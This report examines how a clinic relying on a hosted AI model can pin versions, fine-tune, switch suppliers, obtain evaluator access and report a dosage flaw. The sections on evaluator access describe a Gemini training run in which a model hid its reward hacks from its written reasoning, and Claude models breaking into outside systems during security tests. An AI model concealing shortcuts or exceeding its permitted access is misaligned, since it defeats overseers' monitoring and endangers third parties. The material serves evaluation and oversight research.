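Owners often sell a model under a name that includes a date, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. Customers can request this exact name to stay on the same version when a newer one comes out. Developers call this pinning. It protects customers from flaws introduced in later versions, but if a clinic pins a version that gives wrong doses, that version will keep giving them even if the owner fixes the problem in a later one. The owner may also still change the classifiers it runs around the pinned model.

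It is most useful once the clinic has tested its instructions and filter, since those results apply only to the version it tested. How long they stay useful depends on the retirement terms. OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS's *Model lifecycle* and Google Cloud set the following ones. (Bedrock is the service through which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells many companies' models.)

| Where the customer gets the model | Notice before a released model ends | Other limits |
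|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | Can be shorter for safety or compliance reasons |
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days | Requests fail after retirement |
| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months for most, 45 days for the rest | No new customers or fine-tuning during the notice period |
| Google Cloud | Retirement date typically set at release | No new access or fine-tuning in the last month |

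Anthropic gave close to its minimum notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, announcing the retirement on 30 September 2026 and retiring the model on 30 November. The company says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that retirement forces users to migrate and carries safety risks. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again, but customers can't run a model while it is only in storage.

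A customer can sometimes pay to keep using a model for longer. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and AWS lets customers make private arrangements with model owners. Extended access need not be expensive for a small user. Barking Iguana, a practitioner's blog, gives Amazon's extended rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At that rate, the clinic would pay $960 a month if each conversation used 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

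### Fine-tuning on the owner's servers

If the owner allows it, customers can fine-tune their own version of a model by uploading questions with correct answers. The usual method trains a small set of additional weights that work together with the original ones. Google Cloud suggests at least 100 examples and advises customers to try better instructions first. It also offers a method in which the model produces several answers to each question and the customer's program scores them from −1 to 1. The clinic's program could give a high score to any answer with a dose in the approved range.

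Fine-tuning can change how the model answers questions that no instruction covers. It may also leave the error in place for medicines missing from the examples, so the clinic would have to test for both effects. The computing can be very cheap. AWS News Feed (2026) describes a small training job on one of Amazon's Nova models that took an hour and a half and cost $2.18. Pharmacists' time for writing and checking the examples would cost far more.

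The greater difficulty is finding a good model to fine-tune. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting training jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that its newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". That argument is reasonable for tone and format, but weaker for a clinic that needs to correct something false the model learned.

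Other services mostly offer fine-tuning for smaller or older models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced on 20 November 2026 that fine-tuning was generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the November entries for the more capable Gemini 4 models don't mention fine-tuning. The models AWS lists for fine-tuning include Amazon's own and Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic retired from its own API in April.

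A fine-tuned model usually depends on its base model, so a customer can lose its correction when the owner retires the base model. In the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer described running a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in a production service. Google planned to shut down Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2026 and, when the customer posted, offered no fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model.

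### What GPT-4o's customers could keep

The retirement of GPT-4o shows how much customers' options depend on how they get the model. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users objected. On 29 January 2026, the company announced a second withdrawal, which took effect 15 days later. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it wanted to focus on the models most people use.

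| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT conversations |
| 17 February 2026 | chatgpt-4o-latest, a version sold through the API |
| 3 April 2026 | GPT-4o in custom assistants that business and education customers had built inside ChatGPT |
| 1 October 2026 | The standard model on Microsoft's cloud |
| 14 January 2027 | The remaining dated versions in OpenAI's API, and fine-tuned copies of them |
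| 1 October 2027 | Fine-tuned copies on Microsoft's cloud |

The dates come from OpenAI's notices, including *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and *Deprecations*, and from a schedule Microsoft published in mid-2026.

ChatGPT users kept their conversations and custom assistants, but OpenAI automatically moved both to newer models. Anyone who had tailored an assistant's instructions to GPT-4o then had to retest them on a model they hadn't chosen. API customers kept the dated versions for almost another year. OpenAI gave them notice of the final shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. On the page that lists this notice, OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less.

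After OpenAI's shutdown, a customer with a fine-tuned GPT-4o keeps the examples it wrote but loses the trained copy. OpenAI will stop accepting new training jobs eight days before the shutdown. A customer that fine-tuned the same model through Microsoft can use its copy until October 2027, so identical corrections can last more than eight months longer there.

Many of the people who objected to GPT-4o's retirement wanted to keep its warmth rather than protect a safety correction. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used the model daily. Some complained that GPT-5.2 felt different, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that look for possible health concerns and discourage users from forming relationships with the model. The behaviour these users wanted to keep was partly what OpenAI was trying to correct. This is an argument for letting owners retire models, because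 a permanent right to stay on an old version would also have preserved the flaw.

### Switching supplier

A clinic that has to replace its model can also consider other companies' models. It may not need a new contract, because the large cloud platforms sell models from several owners. In November 2026, Google Cloud added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, three models from Meta and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The clinic can reuse its instructions, filter and test questions, but it has to check that they still work with the new model.

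That check can take more work than the move. Suppose the clinic wants to know whether a new model halves the rate of bad answers, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 9,400 answers from each model. At three minutes per answer, a pharmacist would need 940 hours to read both sets. If the clinic tests only questions about doses, where 1 answer in 30 is bad, it needs about 1,400 answers from each model, which take 140 hours to read. A clinic with 60 days' notice could manage the second test but probably not the first.

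### The argument that safety is not a property of the model

For some flaws, these measures work better than a repair by the owner, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in March 2024 in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may look ordinary, and the harm is in the linked page, which the model never receives. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. The defence therefore belongs in email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses, which can check the link.

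More generally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. When it does, training it to be more cautious will lead to both missed dangers and needless refusals. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout and the weather, while work on frontier models typically looks at the model apart from any particular use.

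A clinic that uses a shared model knows when a patient is a child or has kidney disease and a normal adult dose would be dangerous. It can give the model the patient's age or send the question to a pharmacist. The model's owner might have to make it refuse dosage questions from everyone to protect that patient.

The argument is mainly about misuse. It doesn't cover people's overreliance on flawed models for medical advice, and its authors say it makes sense to study the model for such harms. They also make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which they say models should learn to refuse. They think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the cost, since developers profit from the beneficial uses.

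### Flaws that customers cannot reach

If a shared model has learned the wrong maximum dose for a medicine, it gives every clinic that wrong dose until the owner corrects it. A large hospital group that filters out the error itself may stop pressing the owner for a fix, which leaves smaller customers with less help.

The filter may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks, because many filters are language models trained on much the same text. Suppose 100 of the 200 bad answers come from a mistake common in that text, and the filter catches only 10% of those and 80% of the rest. It then stops 90 bad answers a month instead of 160. A list of doses written by pharmacists avoids this problem for the medicines it covers, but it won't catch errors that nobody thought to list.

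A customer's safety measures protect only its own users. A jailbreak that makes a hosted model explain how to build a weapon can work for anyone with an account, and it may endanger people who have never used the model. A filter that one customer, such as a clinic, adds to its own service doesn't protect those people.

Sometimes the flaw is in the owner's safeguards. If the owner's classifier cuts off answers before the warning at the end, a clinic using the model can attach a standard warning to every answer. But it can't see which rule stopped the original warning, or whether the classifier is removing anything else.

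## Access needed to find the cause and test a repair

Suppose the clinic has traced many of its remaining bad answers to one medicine, for which the shared model gives too high a maximum dose. The clinic will have a stronger case with the owner if it can explain what causes the error, and later it will want to check whether the repair worked. How well an outsider can do either depends on what the owner lets it see and change.

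### Five kinds of access

Bucknall and Trager sort the ways of working with a model into five categories. Sampling means sending the model questions and collecting its answers. Fine-tuning means training it further. Inspecting means looking at its internals, such as its weights or its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Modifying means changing those internals and watching how the answers change. The fifth category is information about the system, including its training data, copies saved during training, and how the owner trained it.

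Each kind of access helps with a different question about a flaw. The table matches them for the clinic's wrong dose.

| Access | Question | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Does the flaw recur? | Ask about the medicine many times and count the wrong doses |
| Inspecting | What triggers it? | Compare activations for questions that produce the wrong dose and questions that don't |
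| Information about the system | What in training caused it? | Search the training data for the wrong dose |
| Fine-tuning | Does a proposed repair hold? | Train a repaired copy a little further and see whether the wrong dose returns |
| Modifying | Did the repair break something else? | Put old activations back into the repaired model and see which new faults disappear |

Bucknall and Trager collected 66 safety papers in April 2023 and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what kinds of model access researchers use. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 relied on internal access to a model. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, while ten used open models. Nineteen papers in the sample were about making models more honest, helpful or otherwise better behaved, which is the work closest to repairing a flaw. None of the 19 used models through an API, and nearly three-quarters involved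 fine-tuning. The search began with the companies' own publications, so it probably exaggerates how common internal access is, but that would not explain why academics had so little of it. Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that access could decide whether they took on a project.

### What answers alone can show

Sampling is enough to confirm that a flaw recurs, but a rare flaw can take hundreds of questions to find. If the API also returns word probabilities, the clinic could read a 0.5% chance of the wrong dose directly at the point where the model chooses the number. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to get more accurate estimates from fewer samples. It works best when the mistake is a single word or number, since a long answer can go wrong in many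 places.

Charnock and colleagues divide model access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. An evaluator with black-box access sees only what the model writes. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as word probabilities, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change all of the model's internals.

Their black-box category still includes more access than an ordinary customer gets. An evaluator may be able to read the model's written reasoning, switch off the classifiers around it, and question a version that the owner has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Switching off the classifiers would test one of the clinic's possible explanations. If the missing warning at the end of an answer reappears, a classifier was removing it, and the evaluator has found the cause without access to the model's internals.

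### Finding the trigger and the cause

The wrong dose might appear only when a patient uses a brand name, writes in Spanish or gives a child's weight in pounds. An outsider who sees only the model's answers has to vary such conditions and count the mistakes. Ten conditions, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, and asking 30 questions for each combination produces more than 30,000 answers to check.

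Inspecting the model could narrow the search. An evaluator might find that some activations differ whenever the brand name leads to the wrong dose. To test whether this difference causes the error, the evaluator could copy those activations from a run that gives the right dose into one that gives the wrong dose. If the answer changes to the right dose, that is good evidence that the error arises there. Bucknall and Trager describe a version of this technique, called path patching.

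How well this would work on a frontier model is uncertain. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees agreed in 2023 that methods for interpreting models were at a very early stage, and one was fairly confident that none could yet support firm claims about safety. Charnock and colleagues cite later studies in which white-box methods uncovered behaviour that questioning the model had missed entirely. But most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, and Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed one.

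An evaluator who knows what triggers the error still has to find out how the model learned it. The evaluator could put the same question to copies of the model saved at different points in training. If an early copy already gives the wrong dose, the mistake probably came from the large body of text the model first learned from. If only later copies give it, the fine-tuning examples are a more likely source. The evaluator could then search the data for the wrong number. The owner could allow this without handing over the data by answering a limited number of queries about whether it contains a given piece of text. A match would only suggest a cause, since the model may have read the right dose just as often.

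Without such information, outsiders can misdiagnose a flaw. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human ratings of its answers. After publication, several credible sources told the author that the developer had not done this, which left the explanation without a basis.

Even owners, who have every kind of access, can miss serious flaws. In 2026 Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. It added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) that encourage it. An outside evaluator could have devised the hacking exercise but could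 not have changed the training environments.

### Testing a repair

When the owner announces a repair, the clinic can test it on questions about doses, where 1 answer in 30 used to be bad. If the repair did nothing, 89 good answers in a row would occur by luck only 5% of the time. Showing that the rate has fallen at least tenfold, to below 1 in 300, takes about 900 good answers in a row. A pharmacist who spent three minutes on each would need 45 hours to read them. The clinic should write new questions for this test, because an owner that trained the model on the reported examples may have corrected only those.

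Even 900 good answers would not show whether the repair removed the mistake or only stopped the model from giving the wrong dose. An evaluator with fine-tuning access could test this by training a copy of the repaired model on a few examples of the old mistake. Any model can learn a wrong dose this way, so the evaluator needs a comparison, such as an invented wrong dose for a different medicine. If the old mistake returns after 20 examples but the invented one takes 200, the repair has probably hidden the old mistake without removing it. This matters most for customers who fine-tune their own copies, since their training could bring the mistake back by accident.

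A repair can also do damage elsewhere, for instance by making the model refuse pharmacists' ordinary questions. To detect a rise in refusals from 1% to 2%, with the same chance of success as in the clinic's earlier comparison of suppliers, an evaluator needs about 2,300 answers from each version. Software can count refusals, so this test takes much less work than checking doses, but it requires the old version, which the owner may already have withdrawn. Sampling both versions can show that refusals rose. An evaluator who can also modify the new model can restore the old version's activations and see whether the refusals stop, which would link them to the repair.

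These results apply to the system as it was on the day of the test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks because owners change models and the software around them. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an important assumption no longer holds. For the clinic, a new classifier or a change to the owner's standing instructions would justify repeating at least some of the tests.

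### Google's misplaced penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text appeals to evaluators as evidence because anyone can read it, but a training error at Google shows that the text can make a problem look smaller while the problem grows.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training error involving reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score during training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. For example, a model that writes software might alter a test so that its faulty program passes. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could lose points for writing about a shortcut.

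Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

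Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise in hacking features means it took 26% more by the end.

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these assumptions, the number of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. The number of words about shortcuts fell much faster, perhaps because the model wrote less about each one it mentioned.

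A reviewer who saw only the written reasoning would have found less than half as much talk of hacking as before, which is also what a successful repair would look like. The reviewer would have had to examine the solutions to find the shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention and discover the mistake.

Finding out why the model mentioned hacks less often took even more access. Google had a comparable run in which the scoring system no longer had access to the reasoning, and there the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop. An outside evaluator with the reasoning and the solutions could have noticed that they disagreed, but would have needed the training records to learn about the penalty.

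The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to a frontier model. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, since training discourages whatever lowers a model's score. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. An evaluator may therefore trust a model's reasoning without knowing how well the model can control it.

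The clinic could run into the same problem. Its assistant's reasoning might sometimes include a note of uncertainty about the maximum dose before the assistant gives a wrong one. If the owner trained the model not to write such notes, they could disappear while the wrong doses continued. Comparing the assistant's doses with a list that pharmacists have checked would be a safer test.

### What evaluators get today

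Charnock and colleagues set out three levels of access and match them to standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers and written reasoning, saved copies, versions without refusal training, classifiers on or off | The owner's standing instructions, topics in the training data, safeguards in use | Best practice |
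| 2 | Word probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, classifier responses | How the owner ran its own tests, settings for the deployed model | State of the art |
| 3 | Full activations, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training goal, the classifiers themselves | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports | More innovative |

All three levels assume at least 20 business days for testing, which is appropriate for most evaluations under the code. Evaluators often get much less, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 they had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests, so they tend to find only obvious weaknesses. More information helps little if evaluators don't have time to read it, though word probabilities can save some time by reducing the number of model answers they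 need.

The third level would help most in finding the cause of the clinic's wrong dose, because it includes details of the training data. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had disclosed more about its training data than the first level requires. They relied on public documents, so companies may have given some evaluators more information privately.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest of their four levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out any deception large enough to matter. The first level describes the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. If an auditor confirmed a repair, the clinic would need to know whether the auditor had tested the repaired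 model or accepted the owner's account of it.

The two papers' agreement that evaluators need more access is weaker support than it may seem, because the papers share two authors and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models. Both papers were also written with large risks in mind, and Charnock and colleagues concentrate on testing before release. A clinic that finds a dosage error after release would have to persuade an evaluator to take up its case, unless the model's owner also gave customers access.

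### Deeper access without the weights

An owner can give outsiders more access to a model while keeping the weights on its own servers. Bucknall and Trager recommend a research API, a version of the ordinary interface with extra functions for approved researchers. It would return word probabilities, allow fine-tuning and offer families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or amount of fine-tuning. If the clinic's wrong dose appeared in a fine-tuned model but not in its otherwise identical parent, an evaluator would know to look for the cause in the fine-tuning, without seeing any weights.

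Bucknall and Trager describe differentiated access, in which the owner gives sensitive functions only to people it trusts, and only the functions their project needs. A board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualifies. The board would have to define research, and the usual definition might exclude a pharmacist with a list of wrong doses.

Some material is too sensitive for any remote interface. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to a few members of an audit team at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it for them. The organisation OpenMined proposes that auditors write their tests using mock data and a mock system. The tests would then run remotely on the real data and system. The auditors would get the results without handling the real material, but they could struggle to work out why a test failed.

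### Anthropic's usage-data pilot

Records of a model's use can show how often a flaw occurs outside a test. Owners rarely share them, partly because conversations contain private information. In August 2026 Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

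Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered them for every conversation. A tool called Anthropic Insights then grouped the answers, so the researchers received only each group's description and size. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo.

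The agreements let the researchers publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information, and material that would help people break its rules. It removed or edited groups that described how users got around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), these changes affected 3% to 4.3% of conversations in each study. The loss is small for research on how people work but larger for research on jailbreaks.

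In the method's only privacy test so far, researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data and could not identify any. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size in response.

The clinic would learn little from a study like this. Anthropic excluded all conversations from API and business customers, which would include the clinic's own. The tool also drops small groups of conversations. If 1 in 1,000 consumer conversations asked about a dose, a sample of 250,000 would contain 250 such conversations, and at the clinic's rate of 1 in 30, only about 8 would include a wrong answer. Claude would probably miss some of those, because a model that has learned the wrong maximum dose can't reliably detect answers that exceed the correct one.

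The researchers also could not check Claude's judgement by reading the conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of AI conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading groups when applied to Claude's users. Anthropic also warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. A study of harmful answers should therefore let Claude report that nothing was wrong.

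### Theft, misuse and staff time

Owners have good reasons to limit deeper access. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and access to activations may help someone reconstruct parts of the model. A rival can train a cheaper model even on ordinary answers. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

Access could also be misused. A version of the model without refusal training could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack, and leaked notes on how to bypass a classifier would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and answer these objections with safeguards that other industries already use. An owner can keep the weights on its own servers, give evaluators temporary accounts limited to what they need, and log everything they do. It can also screen staff, require confidentiality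 agreements and confine the most sensitive documents to a supervised room.

These are sensible precautions, but their use elsewhere does not show how well they would protect a frontier model, whose weights a thief could copy and keep. Some of the more technical safeguards also need work. For example, secure enclaves, which let people run computations on data they cannot see, still require everyone involved to be online at once. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think frontier companies could offer the second level of access today without significant security risk. That seems plausible, since companies have already offered most of its individual functions at some point.

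The strength of the security objection also depends on the flaw. To study a jailbreak for weapons instructions, an evaluator may need the material the owner wants to protect. The clinic's evaluator needs word probabilities for questions about one medicine, a few saved copies of the model and a search for one number in the training data. None of this would help anyone build a weapon, although the saved copies and the data search could expose trade secrets. The risk of misuse is therefore a weak reason for the owner to refuse the clinic's evaluator all deeper access.

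Confidentiality can also keep the public from learning what researchers find. Bucknall and Trager propose sharing sensitive details of a model only with trusted researchers who agree not to pass them on, and they accept that this could limit what those researchers publish. An evaluator might learn exactly why the model gives the wrong dose but be allowed to tell the clinic only that the owner knows the cause.

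Staff time may be the hardest objection to answer. Someone at the company has to set up accounts, supervise evaluators and review what information leaves the company, possibly just before a release, when the same engineers are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a dedicated contact person and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Anthropic's pilot partnerships began in February 2026, and when the company published in August, two of the three groups were still finishing their reports. Anthropic called the work expensive and slow by its usual research standards, even though it had chosen groups it already knew and trusted. If a similar arrangement took six months, the clinic would see another 1,200 bad answers in that time, at its rate of 200 a month.

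## Reporting a flaw and getting an answer

The clinic can report the wrong dose its model gave without waiting for deeper access. To get the dose corrected, it has to describe the error well enough for the owner's engineers to find it, send the report to somebody who handles that kind of flaw, and persuade them that the error is serious. The owner sets most of the rules. It decides which kinds of flaws it accepts reports on, how serious each flaw is and how long a repair may take, and it sometimes forbids whoever found the flaw from publishing it.

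### What to record

In March 2025, Longpre and Appel presented a standard form for reporting AI flaws in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, one of several proposals they wrote with 32 co-authors. The person reporting a flaw names the system, gives the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and says which policy it violates. Tags help the system's owner set priorities. For a flaw in a model's answers, they also recommend recording how often the bad answer appears.

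That number matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the clinic asks about the medicine 100 times and gets 12 wrong doses, which puts the true error rate between about 7% and 20%. If the report gives only one example, an engineer who tries the question ten times may conclude that there is no flaw, because at a 12% error rate there is a 28% chance that all ten answers will be correct.

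The same model can also behave differently depending on how people access it. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers told them that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the finder accessed it, and where the finder is, because location affects which laws apply. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. The clinic should therefore add these details, along with its standing instructions, the exact question and the approved leaflet that gives the right dose. It should test with invented patients so that the report contains no medical records.

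Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, because that affects how urgently they treat it. Of the 12 systems, only Google's and the one run by CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, include this question.

A report should never include child sexual abuse material, because possessing or sending it can be a crime even if an AI model generated it. Someone who finds that a model produces such material should ask the authorities how to report the flaw.

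### Which flaws owners accept

Software companies usually take reports under a disclosure policy, which explains what outsiders may test and where to report flaws, or through a bug bounty, which also pays for valid reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how well these arrangements cover AI. They used product lists from the research firm Gartner to identify 264 companies that sell AI products. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines, and recorded which AI flaws the policies accept or exclude.

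| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Company has no disclosure channel | 36% | 96 of 264 companies |
| Policy mentions AI flaws | 18% | 48 of 264 companies |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) in scope | 90% | 9 of 10 mentions |
| Harmful or insecure output in scope | 45% | 10 of 22 mentions |
| Jailbreaks in scope | 27% | 3 of 11 mentions |
| Hallucination (false or invented answers) in scope | 14% | 1 of 7 mentions |

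The 27% for jailbreaks is three of 11 mentions. Only those three companies, about 1% of the sample, explicitly accepted jailbreak reports. For hallucination, the paper's introduction gives 17%, but its counts give 14%. Companies may accept reports of flaws that their policies don't mention. The coding company Cursor, for example, has patched AI flaws although its policy doesn't cover them.

Owners of frontier models do better than the 36% average suggests. Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws. Companies such as data science platforms, 68% of which had no channel, raise the average. The owner of the clinic's model therefore almost certainly has an address for reports, though perhaps not for this kind of report.

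Companies accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property far more readily than reports of flaws that mislead users. This fits their incentives, since a company bears the whole loss when its model is stolen but little of the harm when the model gives a user the wrong drug dose. A more innocent explanation is that a theft or data leak either happened or didn't, and an engineer can usually fix the flaw that allowed it. When companies explained why they excluded AI flaws, eight cited too little demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably.

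The clinic's wrong dose would probably count as a hallucination. It could kill a patient, but it has no security impact in the usual sense because nobody breaks into anything. In its policy, OpenAI put false information "strictly out of scope" for its bounty, reasoning that such problems take significant research to solve. OpenAI was one of eight companies that offered a separate channel, such as a form or an email address, for reporting AI problems without a reward.

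Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving companies in their sample, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably over-represents newsworthy failures, but the gap is still large.

A patient who spots the wrong dose may also not know where to report it, because the clinic's assistant may not reveal whose model it uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on somebody else's model, like the clinic, either forward reports to the model's owner or tell people where to send them.

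The clinic can also choose among the following channels, which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues describe in their survey. One of them, FLARE-AI, is their own new form for sending one report to several recipients.

| Channel | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No |
| OpenAI's bug bounty | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No |
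| Anthropic's form on the bounty platform HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 6 | Yes |

A vulnerability here usually means a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The clinic can therefore use only the last two channels in the table and, if OpenAI owns the model, OpenAI's content form. The AI Incident Database can put the error on public record but cannot fix it.

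### Google's case for keeping jailbreaks out

Google pays up to $20,000 for serious flaws in its AI products, such as an attack that changes a victim's account or data, but the programme excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes a company statement that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and that people should report those through the feedback functions in its products. Google has also argued that fixing such issues takes long-term work across several disciplines. Piao and colleagues quote two further reasons from Google's policies, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible.

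The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is reasonable when the model swears, but much weaker when it explains how to build a weapon, because that puts people outside the session at risk.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that repairs need not take long, citing methods that let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Both know the reporting channels first-hand, and both would gain if owners opened and paid for more of them.

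Google and its critics may be describing different fixes. A filter against a known jailbreak can be quick to build, while making the model itself resist all jailbreaks is an unsolved research problem. That difficulty is a reason not to promise a full fix by a certain date, but it does not explain why a company would decline a detailed report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's feedback functions. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. Google has another form for illegal content, but does not guarantee that it will act on a submission. Neither option has room to explain how a jailbreak works. The clinic would have a similar problem, because it could use a thumbs-down to report one wrong answer but not to show that 12 in 100 were wrong.

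### Payment and confidentiality

OpenAI now offers a top bug bounty of $172,000, with bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

In return, the finder may have to keep quiet. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which focuses on biological threats, requires finders to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may tell people that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's agreement likewise covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

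Owners have good reason to want secrecy before a repair, because a published jailbreak could help somebody make a weapon. Some secrecy may be justified afterwards too, since the same method may still work on another company's model. But that company can protect itself only if somebody tells it about the flaw, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements don't clearly allow the finder to do so. They propose narrower terms. A finder would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe the work in general terms after a repair or an agreed period, and could inform governments and other affected companies at any time.

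Anthropic already uses looser terms for jailbreaks that unlock hacking skills in Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, but the programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the looser terms to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened this channel after the US government intervened over the model. The timing supports them, but the risks also differ, because engineers can patch the software that a jailbroken model attacks, while instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous once they are public.

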